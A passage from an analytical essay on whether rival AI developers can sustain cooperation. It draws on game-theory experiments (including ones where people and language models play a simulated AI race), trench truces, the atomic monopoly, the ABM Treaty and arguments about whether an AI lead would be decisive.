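Communication also helps people cooperate. Gary Charness found that people reached the better equilibrium in a one-shot stag hunt when one player could send the other a message first. Promises are weaker evidence of what the other player will do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but laboratory data in Andres's 2023 study support the model described earlier. People cooperated more readily when they could communicate, though the payoff for cooperating alone still mattered.

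Fréchette and Yuksel also changed the payoffs for people who were already playing, so that steady mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, but kept a 75% chance of another round. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, cooperation fell quickly. This suggests that people who have been cooperating do not continue for long once the incentives are gone. A gradual change might have a different effect, but the pooled survey can't be used to check this because it excludes games in which the chance of another round changes during play.

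### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment that more closely resembles an AI race. Two online participants each ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

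Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, but only for the winner. A winner who had a setback lost everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds in both groups. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. In the 10% group, added later, people chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance.

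Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference to how people played, which is surprising because the incentives were so different. If a participant considers only always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe, the study's expected payoffs make the race a stag hunt in both groups. To prefer Safe, the participant must be at least 68% confident that the other player will also play Safe when the maximum risk is 60%, but needs only 3% confidence when it is 90%. More flexible strategies complicate this comparison, because a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe, at little risk.

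Inexperience may be part of the reason. Each participant ran only one race, and the students in the prisoner's dilemma experiments also took little account of the incentives in their first game. The race participants had to pass a test on the rules, but they had not seen how a race turns out before running their own.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The clearest was that participants responded to their opponent's last move. In the fullest analysis, participants who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of model the researchers had preregistered, the odds ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

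The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was significant only when the analysis also included each participant's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that ignores these combinations finds no tendency for people who were behind to take more risks. The effect of position is hard to isolate because choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead.

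The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people respond to recklessness with recklessness, and weaker evidence that they become reckless when they fall behind. It cannot test how the likelihood of future rounds affects play, because every group had the same ending rule. A single round is also not a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones (theorists call this game Deadlock). The experiment also leaves out the shared disaster that makes mutual restraint attractive in the models of Fudenberg and Koh, because a setback harms only the company that suffers it.

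### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play this race under the same rules. The table compares seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
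| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

People varied widely around their average, from those who were nearly always safe to those who almost never were. Most of the models varied much less. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four rough types, and 99% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into the most cautious one. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its mix of the four types was different.

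The models also responded to different things. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the two companies, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Two models could therefore take similar risks on average and still react differently when a rival sped up.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. But when the prompt included a short description of the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead.

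A model can choose a move without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each move raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. When they retold the same game as different stories, that share ranged from 0% to about 33%. Larger models might do better, but these results are a reason to check what a model has understood before inferring a strategy from its moves.

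The evolutionary model from the human study is no better as a forecast. Pham and colleagues report that, at its main setting, the model predicts a fall in Unsafe play from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. People showed no such change. In the version of the story about technology companies, Qwen2.5-7B never chose Unsafe at any level of risk.

### Language models and the chance of another round

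Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did vary the horizon. They ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and ten fixed strategies, including Tit for Tat and the trigger strategy. Every prompt gave the model the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the game would end after each round. After each of the first four phases, the strategies that had scored best gained copies and the others lost them. The table gives the models' overall rates of cooperation.

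| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With the payoffs in these tournaments, cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and it is risk-dominant if the chance is at least 60%. That chance is above both thresholds in the first two conditions and below both in the third. Gemini's behavior fits the theory, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the third condition, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, and it had no copies left by the third phase of that tournament.

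Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. The mix of opponents also changed as some strategies spread, so a model's cooperation rate reflects its opponents as well as its own tendencies. No condition fell between the two thresholds, so the tournaments don't show whether models, like people, need more than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium to cooperate.

The models also wrote nearly 32,000 short explanations of their moves, many of which mention how long the game might last or what kind of opponent they faced. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the models reason about the future. Gemini's sharp change of behavior supports that view better than the explanations do, since a model can give a sensible reason for a move it would have made anyway. But GPT-4o mini, which received the same information about the ending, cooperated more when the game was likely to end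 sooner.

Both are small models that newer ones have surpassed, and a good score in a tournament is weak evidence of how a government would act. The results matter more directly if companies or governments let AI agents negotiate or respond to rivals on their behalf. An agreement could then depend on which model each side uses and how its prompt describes the situation.

### From students to states

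Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Dal Bó's students earned about $19 on average, and those in the 2011 experiment about $26. In the AI race experiment, participants got £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5. Someone who trusted the wrong partner lost a few cents or pounds and still went home with money. A student might well try cooperating where a government would not dare to.

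The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over to states than its size. Across 15 papers with different payoffs, instructions and groups of people, cooperation rose with the chance of another round and fell when players stood to lose more by cooperating alone. Governments have far more at stake, so they are unlikely to ignore these factors completely. But the 56% cooperation rate among experienced players above the higher threshold is not an estimate of how likely a state would be to cooperate.

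Governments have an advantage in that they can talk, inspect each other and sign agreements, while most of these participants were strangers who could do none of these. But an official who mistakenly trusts a rival may have to answer for it to a parliament or a party, and a state cannot practice on a series of new partners until it has learned which strategies work.

The largest gap is that none of these experiments tested a decisive lead, which would let one side betray the other without leaving it a chance to respond. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, a betrayed player could always defect in the next round. Even in the AI race, a participant who fell behind could still speed up at any point before the race ended, and a rival's progress did not make it end sooner. The experiments measure how people respond when the game is likely to end soon or their partner is untrustworthy.

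An experimenter could add a decisive lead to the running example by giving each betrayal a known chance of winning 40 points and ending the game. With a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation is an equilibrium whether that chance is 5% or 10%, but the required confidence that the other player will cooperate rises from 44% to 75%. If people treat this risk as they treat other risks of cooperating, practiced players should cooperate fairly often when the chance is 5% and seldom when it is 10%.

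## What happened between real rivals when the horizon changed

Soldiers and governments have faced these choices with much more at stake than a few pounds. Three twentieth-century cases offer some evidence: the informal truces of the First World War, the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs, and the 1972 agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and missile defences. In each case, it matters how long the rivals expected to face each other, how quickly either would have noticed a betrayal, and whether the victim could still have punished it.

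### Truces on the Western Front

The first months of the war were mobile and very bloody. Once the armies had dug in, the same small units faced each other for long periods across 100 to 400 yards of open ground, and in many places they began to hold their fire. Axelrod interprets this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. His main source is a 1980 book by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who read diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all 57 British divisions.

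Axelrod's players are battalions of about a thousand men, which could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. He argues that on any given day, shooting to kill was better whatever the other side did, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous if a major battle came. But both battalions preferred quiet to steadily trading casualties for no gain. Their commanders did not share this preference, since the Allies wanted to wear Germany down, and even equal losses would do that if Germany ran out of men first.

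Restraint often began at mealtimes. Each side could have shelled the road that brought up the other's rations, but the other would have shelled back and neither would have eaten. Quiet hours grew longer, and neighboring units copied them. Commanders court-martialled several soldiers for open dealings with the enemy, so later truces were mostly tacit.

Soldiers noticed a betrayal at once and retaliated quickly. One British soldier wrote that his unit rarely fired rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. German snipers shot at a single spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, which showed the British what the snipers could do if provoked.

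Rotation could have undermined the truces, because a battalion changed places with the one behind it about every eight days and its men could foresee a last round. That alone need not have ruined a truce. With one round a day and the payoffs of the running example, cooperation in an eight-round game requires only 14% confidence that the other side will cooperate, and experienced students in games of that length cooperate until near the end. Departing troops also extended the game by explaining the local understandings to their replacements, who continued them.

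The artillery was harder to bring into the truce, because gunners were much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry. Infantrymen gave their own artillery observers food and asked them not to start trouble. They also persuaded their gunners to answer enemy shelling by hitting the enemy's infantry, who would then press their own gunners to stop.

Headquarters disliked the truces but could not tell who was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land. Raids were different. Between ten and two hundred men would enter an enemy trench to kill or capture its occupants, and they returned with prisoners or casualties, which they could not fake. The British command ordered raids to show its French allies that it was doing its share, and apparently did not realise that they were destroying the truces. Earlier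 exchanges of fire had tended to die down, but now headquarters decided how large the retaliation would be, and neither side knew when the next raid would come.

The raids stopped the battalions from choosing restraint, but they did not shorten the horizon. The battalions still expected to face each other and could still punish each other. The change from mobile to static war in 1914 is therefore better evidence about the shadow of the future than the collapse of the truces, although trenches also changed much else about the fighting.

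Truces and raids also changed how soldiers felt. When a salvo landed during one truce, a German from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. After raids, men felt obliged to avenge dead comrades. Axelrod concludes that cooperation and betrayal had each altered the payoffs, which the standard model holds fixed. If so, a broken truce would have been harder to restore than it is in the model.

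Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, doubt that the model explains the truces at all. Ashworth estimates that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the model cannot explain why they appeared in one sector and not another. Ashworth's explanation is that they formed overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units had different attitudes and incentives. He also traces many breakdowns to other causes, such as friction between front-line and other troops and tunnelling under enemy trenches. The soldiers understood reciprocity without game theory, and before the raids began, some predicted that raids would end the truces.

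Seeing the repeated game as a stag hunt answers part of this objection, because a game with both a peaceful and a hostile equilibrium allows for both quiet and violent sectors. But it would fit equally well with truces along half the front or a tenth of it, so most of the explanation still comes from Ashworth's history.

Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, argues that the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire reduced their own risk immediately. T would then be below R even for a single day, and cooperation would not depend on a long future. The disagreement is partly about the length of a round. If a shot draws return fire within minutes, we can treat the return fire either as an immediate risk of shooting or as punishment in the next round of a very fast game.

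### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the United States had a nuclear lead that both sides expected to end. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* (Stanford University Press), most experts thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to catch up, while General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, expected about twenty.

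In June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed to ban the atomic bomb. Bernard Baruch, a veteran adviser to American presidents, presented the American terms to the United Nations in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet terms five days later.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of uranium supplies and dangerous plants | States agree never to make, store or use atomic weapons |
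| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties are working | Owners destroy them within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Checks | The authority runs dangerous plants itself and inspects other work | Checks follow the ban; from November 1946, the proposal includes inspectors under the Security Council |
| Punishment | No country can veto it | The great powers keep their veto |

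Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and its uranium deposits to an international body while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Each side proposed an agreement that might have left the other with the sucker's payoff from the running example.

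Neither government changed its order of steps. Gromyko told the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) that control made no sense until states had decided to prohibit the weapons. He called the authority in Baruch's plan a kind of trust run by American monopolies. American officials had their own reason to delay. The United States was rapidly sending its conventional forces home and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

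Baruch proposed moving in stages, as Schelling would later recommend. But according to Goldschmidt, a former head of France's atomic energy commission, the two sides could not agree on the stage at which the United States would give up its few weapons. Some of the concessions were also hard to divide or reverse. The United States could have scrapped its bombs one at a time, but it would still have known how to build them. Once inspectors had learned about the Soviet Union's uranium and factories, expelling them would not have taken back that information.

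Violations also had to be detected early enough for others to respond. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted to abolish the veto because a long debate could use up the time available for a response. His plan would have made some violations easy to recognise, since only the authority would have been allowed to run dangerous plants and any such plant in other hands would have been a warning. Without an agreement, the United States had much less evidence to work from. In September 1949 its aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test within days of the explosion, but by then the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

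Goldschmidt calls the failure a "tragedy of mutual distrust", which would make it a stag hunt that went wrong. Soviet documents give some reason to doubt this. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had already ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. Stalin accepted the idea of inspection in November 1946, after a Soviet scientific adviser warned that opposing all verification made the Soviet position look weak. Holloway does not think this shows that Stalin considered an agreement possible or even desirable. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control.

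Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The first remark suggests a prisoner's dilemma, and the second suggests a stag hunt without trust. Both remarks could be true, and neither government ever made an offer that would have shown which game they were playing. The UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

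### Why the lead did not end the contest

The commitment problem gave the United States a motive to attack while its lead lasted, and some Americans argued for doing so. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a military report of December 1947 that called for a new definition of aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider it and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

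Preventive war never became American policy. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview soon afterwards and lost his post. These most public appeals came after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and ended the American nuclear monopoly. The strategist Bernard Brodie later described the advocates as a very small but earnest minority.

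One explanation is that the United States had too few bombs. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, count 13 warheads at the end of June 1947, and the main model took a long time to assemble. The stockpile grew, but American planners still did not expect it to win a war quickly. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a secret Joint Chiefs of Staff study from May 1949, considers an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities over about a month. Even assuming that the planned number of bombs would reach their targets, it estimates that the attack would destroy only 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. It predicts that as many as 2.7 million people might die, but that the Soviet government would not surrender and most of its people would become more willing to fight.

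The committee also concluded that the attack would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore have punished an American attack without atomic bombs, although shortages of fuel and equipment would have weakened its forces as the war went on. The monopoly was a large lead in one weapon but not a decisive lead, because the Soviet Union could retaliate and was catching up.

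Moral restraint is another explanation. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, and Gentile thinks that an American ideal of never striking first helped keep preventive war out of official policy. But Gentile also warns that Truman was reading a later policy of deterrence back into these years, when military planners were mainly preparing to win a war. The planners were also willing to use atomic bombs. The study of May 1949 recommended preparing to deliver as many as possible promptly if war came.

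Domestic politics also favored restraint. The public had just finished one world war and expected its soldiers home, and Anderson's remarks alarmed people at a time when official policy was to contain the Soviet Union. Because weakness, principle and politics all favored restraint, we cannot tell from this case which of them would have been enough alone. In particular, we cannot tell what Truman would have done with an arsenal that could have disarmed the Soviet Union at little risk.

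### The ABM Treaty and SALT I

By the end of the 1960s, each superpower could expect to devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Ballistic missile defence threatened to change this, because a country that struck first, destroyed many of its rival's missiles on the ground and shot down most of the rest might escape serious punishment. With such a defence, a betrayer could expect to fare better after retaliation, so cooperation would require more patience. The defence would also alarm a rival with peaceful intentions.

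This was not obvious to everyone. When US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued for limits on missile defences at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defence was moral and attack was not. But five years later, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I.

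The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended areas with at most 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States had about 1,700 such missiles on land and in submarines, and was fitting many of them with several warheads. Even if 200 Soviet interceptors had all hit their targets, they could have stopped only 200 warheads. The treaty therefore protected each side's power to punish, whereas the 1946 plans would have abolished the weapons and left punishment to the United Nations.

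Each government would also have had years of warning if the other had started building a nationwide missile defence. Such a defence would have needed large radars, which take years to build and are hard to conceal, and the ABM Treaty restricted these as well as interceptors. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they monitored.

These rules were tested in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied a violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States protested throughout but stayed in the treaty. It could wait because one unfinished radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. In the trenches, a violation could kill someone the same day, so soldiers answered it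 immediately.

The rivals' cooperation on defences made one kind of betrayal unprofitable, but they kept competing in weapons. The Interim Agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands of warheads over the following decade.

The long horizon may explain less of the ABM Treaty's success than it seems to. Missile defences were expensive and did not work well, and an attacker could overwhelm them by adding more warheads. They were also unpopular in Congress, where the American programme survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie. The United States opened its one permitted site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months, although the treaty allowed it to stay open. If neither side had much to gain by building more, the temptation payoff was low and restraint was easy.

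The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia was much weaker. Its president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security.

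A simple trigger strategy would have ended cooperation at that point. Russia did declare that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But weeks earlier, Bush and Putin had signed another treaty to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Russia could wait because the planned American defence was far too small to stop its arsenal. In 2018, Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. They may have been a delayed punishment, or Russia may have wanted them anyway.

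### What three cases can establish

Each of these cases disproves a general rule about rivals. The truces show that enemies at war can cooperate without a treaty or affection for each other. The American monopoly shows that a country with a temporary lead in a powerful weapon does not always attack before the lead disappears. The ABM Treaty shows that rivals who distrust each other may agree to remain vulnerable.

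We cannot tell from these cases how often such things happen. Writers on cooperation return to the truces because they are surprising, and to the Baruch Plan because its failure mattered. Rivalries in which nobody tried to cooperate, or in which cooperation failed quietly, are less likely to be written about. In these cases, something else also always changed along with the horizon. When the armies of 1914 dug in, they gained shelter as well as a longer future together, and by 2002 the United States was facing a different and weaker rival.

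The Western Front offers the best chance of a proper test because hundreds of pairs of battalions faced each other under roughly similar conditions. A historian could compare sectors by how long the same units stayed, how exposed they were and whether they were elite troops, to see which best predicted a truce. Northcott and Alexandrova found in 2015 that, despite decades of further work on the theory, nobody had replaced Axelrod's analysis with a better model of the trenches.

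Both nuclear cases involve the same two rivals, and neither ever had a decisive lead over the other. The cases therefore don't show how leaders behave when they could win outright and safely.

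## Whether an AI lead would be decisive

A developer that broke an agreement to pace would at first be only slightly ahead, so its lead would have to grow a great deal to become decisive. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea of a decisive lead prominent. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) that building superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme.

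### How a small lead could grow

The usual reason to expect a lead to grow is that AI could take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call the fully autonomous version of this process an intelligence recursion. They think a country that achieved it could pull away from a rival that had been only months behind.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. The test in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If quality more than doubles, each improvement lets the developer run a more productive AI workforce, so the next improvement arrives sooner. If it less than doubles, progress slows.

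Suppose a leader automates its research six months before its rival, which then follows the same path without copying anything. The AI workforce grows in line with the quality of the algorithms, and their quality first doubles after six months. The table compares two assumptions about what doubling total research effort achieves.

| Times the leader's algorithms have doubled | Leader's advantage if doubling the effort makes algorithms 2.8 times as good | Leader's advantage if it makes them 1.7 times as good |
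|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 4.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 29 times | 1.1 times |

On the first assumption, the leader reaches its tenth doubling after about 26 months, and its six-month head start becomes a huge advantage. On the second, the tenth doubling takes about 12 years and the lead almost disappears. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past algorithmic research are consistent with both, but there is a good chance that returns are high enough for progress to speed up. Even then, the feedback loop would eventually hit other limits.

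Copying would also narrow the gap. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. They also doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. An AI system at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival with a level 15 system, but not a rival with a level 29 system.

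### From better AI to a larger economy

Forethought asks whether the country ahead in AI could outgrow everyone else, in which case it might not need to fight. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do most work, a country can turn output into more labor, which produces more output. Growth could then speed up as an economy gets larger.

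Suppose two economies that do not trade with each other make up 60% and 40% of world output, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. When the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger's share has risen to 86%. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to pull away. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share after AGI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

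Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Banning foreign sales would cost the leading country's companies revenue.

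A reader commenting on Forethought's article argues that secrets would be easier to keep once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the important details and a foreign government would have nobody to recruit as a spy. The commenter thinks a head start of years, and perhaps of months, would then be enough. This argument applies better to research than to robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

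Forethought also raises a version of Hobbes's second reply to the Fool. If 51 of 100 equal partners cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. But a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### How far behind the followers are

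Chinese developers are close behind American ones on tests of current models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3% in October, though it was published by China Daily, a state newspaper, and the two figures may not be comparable.

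A difference of a few percent on a test can still represent months of work. The best open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify, are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as the United States tightens export controls and tries to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models (distillation).

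The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That would have roughly matched the world's largest site in August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the record has since doubled every seven months, which implies that the largest site is now about 14 times as powerful as Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, but if the record keeps doubling at the same pace, Horinger will then have less than 3% of the largest site's computing power.

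Huawei's chip supply is even further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026, and that this gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these figures put Nvidia's total computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. China as a whole is not that far behind, because its developers also use Nvidia chips, some smuggled.

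Chinese developers stay within months of the leaders despite having much less computing power. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts also credited the companies' efficiency. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggling and spying. If the leader paused alone, a follower that mostly copies would have less to copy, but one that makes its own advances could overtake it.

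A leader could try to keep its best models to itself, but it would have to protect them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means keeping out the best-resourced state attackers. Companies could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes.

Small gaps between today's models might be a poor guide to what happens after AI automates research, because computing power would then determine how many AI researchers each side could run. Delaney notes that even if China stole the best American models, it might be unable to compete because it has too few chips to run them. The case for a decisive lead relies more on the large gap in chips than on the small gap in test scores.

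### Whether a lead could disarm a nuclear power

James Fearon, whose models of war and bargaining appeared earlier, thinks that a nuclear-armed state that lost the AGI race could still defend itself. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by making a disarming first strike reliable or by providing an almost perfect defence against nuclear attack.

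A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Suppose there are 200 targets and each attack has an independent 99% chance of success. The chance of destroying them all is 13%, and on average two weapons survive. If each attack is 99.9% likely to succeed, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82%. An attacker would need to know which figure was right, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could work this out, because thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody can test such an operation in advance.

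The defender can also make the task harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and choosing its plans by a physical coin toss that no computer can predict. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the ocean, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior.

Missile defence also cannot stop nuclear bombs that arrive by other means. A state that feared its rival was building a perfect shield could smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities or release underwater drones near its ports. Fearon gives North Korea as an example of how little economic power matters against a nuclear state. It has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins,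 and a nuclear crisis to an auction, which the weaker side can win by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja are less confident. They argue that the advantage would come less from any particular weapon than from inventing new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and that this might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon replies, in effect, that a new idea still has to get through factories, armed forces and political disputes before it becomes a usable weapon, which gives rivals time to respond. He concedes that a sudden ability to disable an enemy's communications could greatly strengthen conventional attacks for a while, and he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals.

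Fearon's argument about survival is strong, but a rival could survive and still be unable to punish a broken AI agreement. A threat of nuclear war is much less believable when a competitor has secretly trained a better model or is growing too fast than when an army is approaching the capital. The economic route that Forethought describes would involve no invasion. Nuclear weapons therefore limit what a winner can take, but they don't give the loser a way to make betrayal unprofitable.

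### When leaders believe in a decisive lead

Leaders will act on their own estimates of how decisive a lead would be. In the earlier illustration, two governments that thought betrayal had a 15% chance of winning the 40-point prize would be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true chance were 2%. A government that knew the true chance might still race if it thought its rival believed it was 15%.

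In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on such beliefs than on the real state of the technology. A mistaken belief alone could therefore cause a preventive attack on a rival's AI industry, and even a government that was already ahead might attack to keep its lead. But Chinese leaders might be happy to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected to copy it and use it better. They would then have reason to spy on American developers but little reason to attack them.

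Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. But Miles Brundage thinks fast competition causes developers to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and competitors usually have reasons to hide their progress.

There is some evidence of what governments believe about an AI lead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled ahead of the rest, and describes plans for American dominance in AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written early in 2026, reports that neither the United States nor China seemed to expect a sudden defeat. According to Mazarr, American officials assumed that they were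 ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which using AI would matter as much as having the best model. The White House's view is compatible with the ones Mazarr describes, since even a great divergence can take decades.

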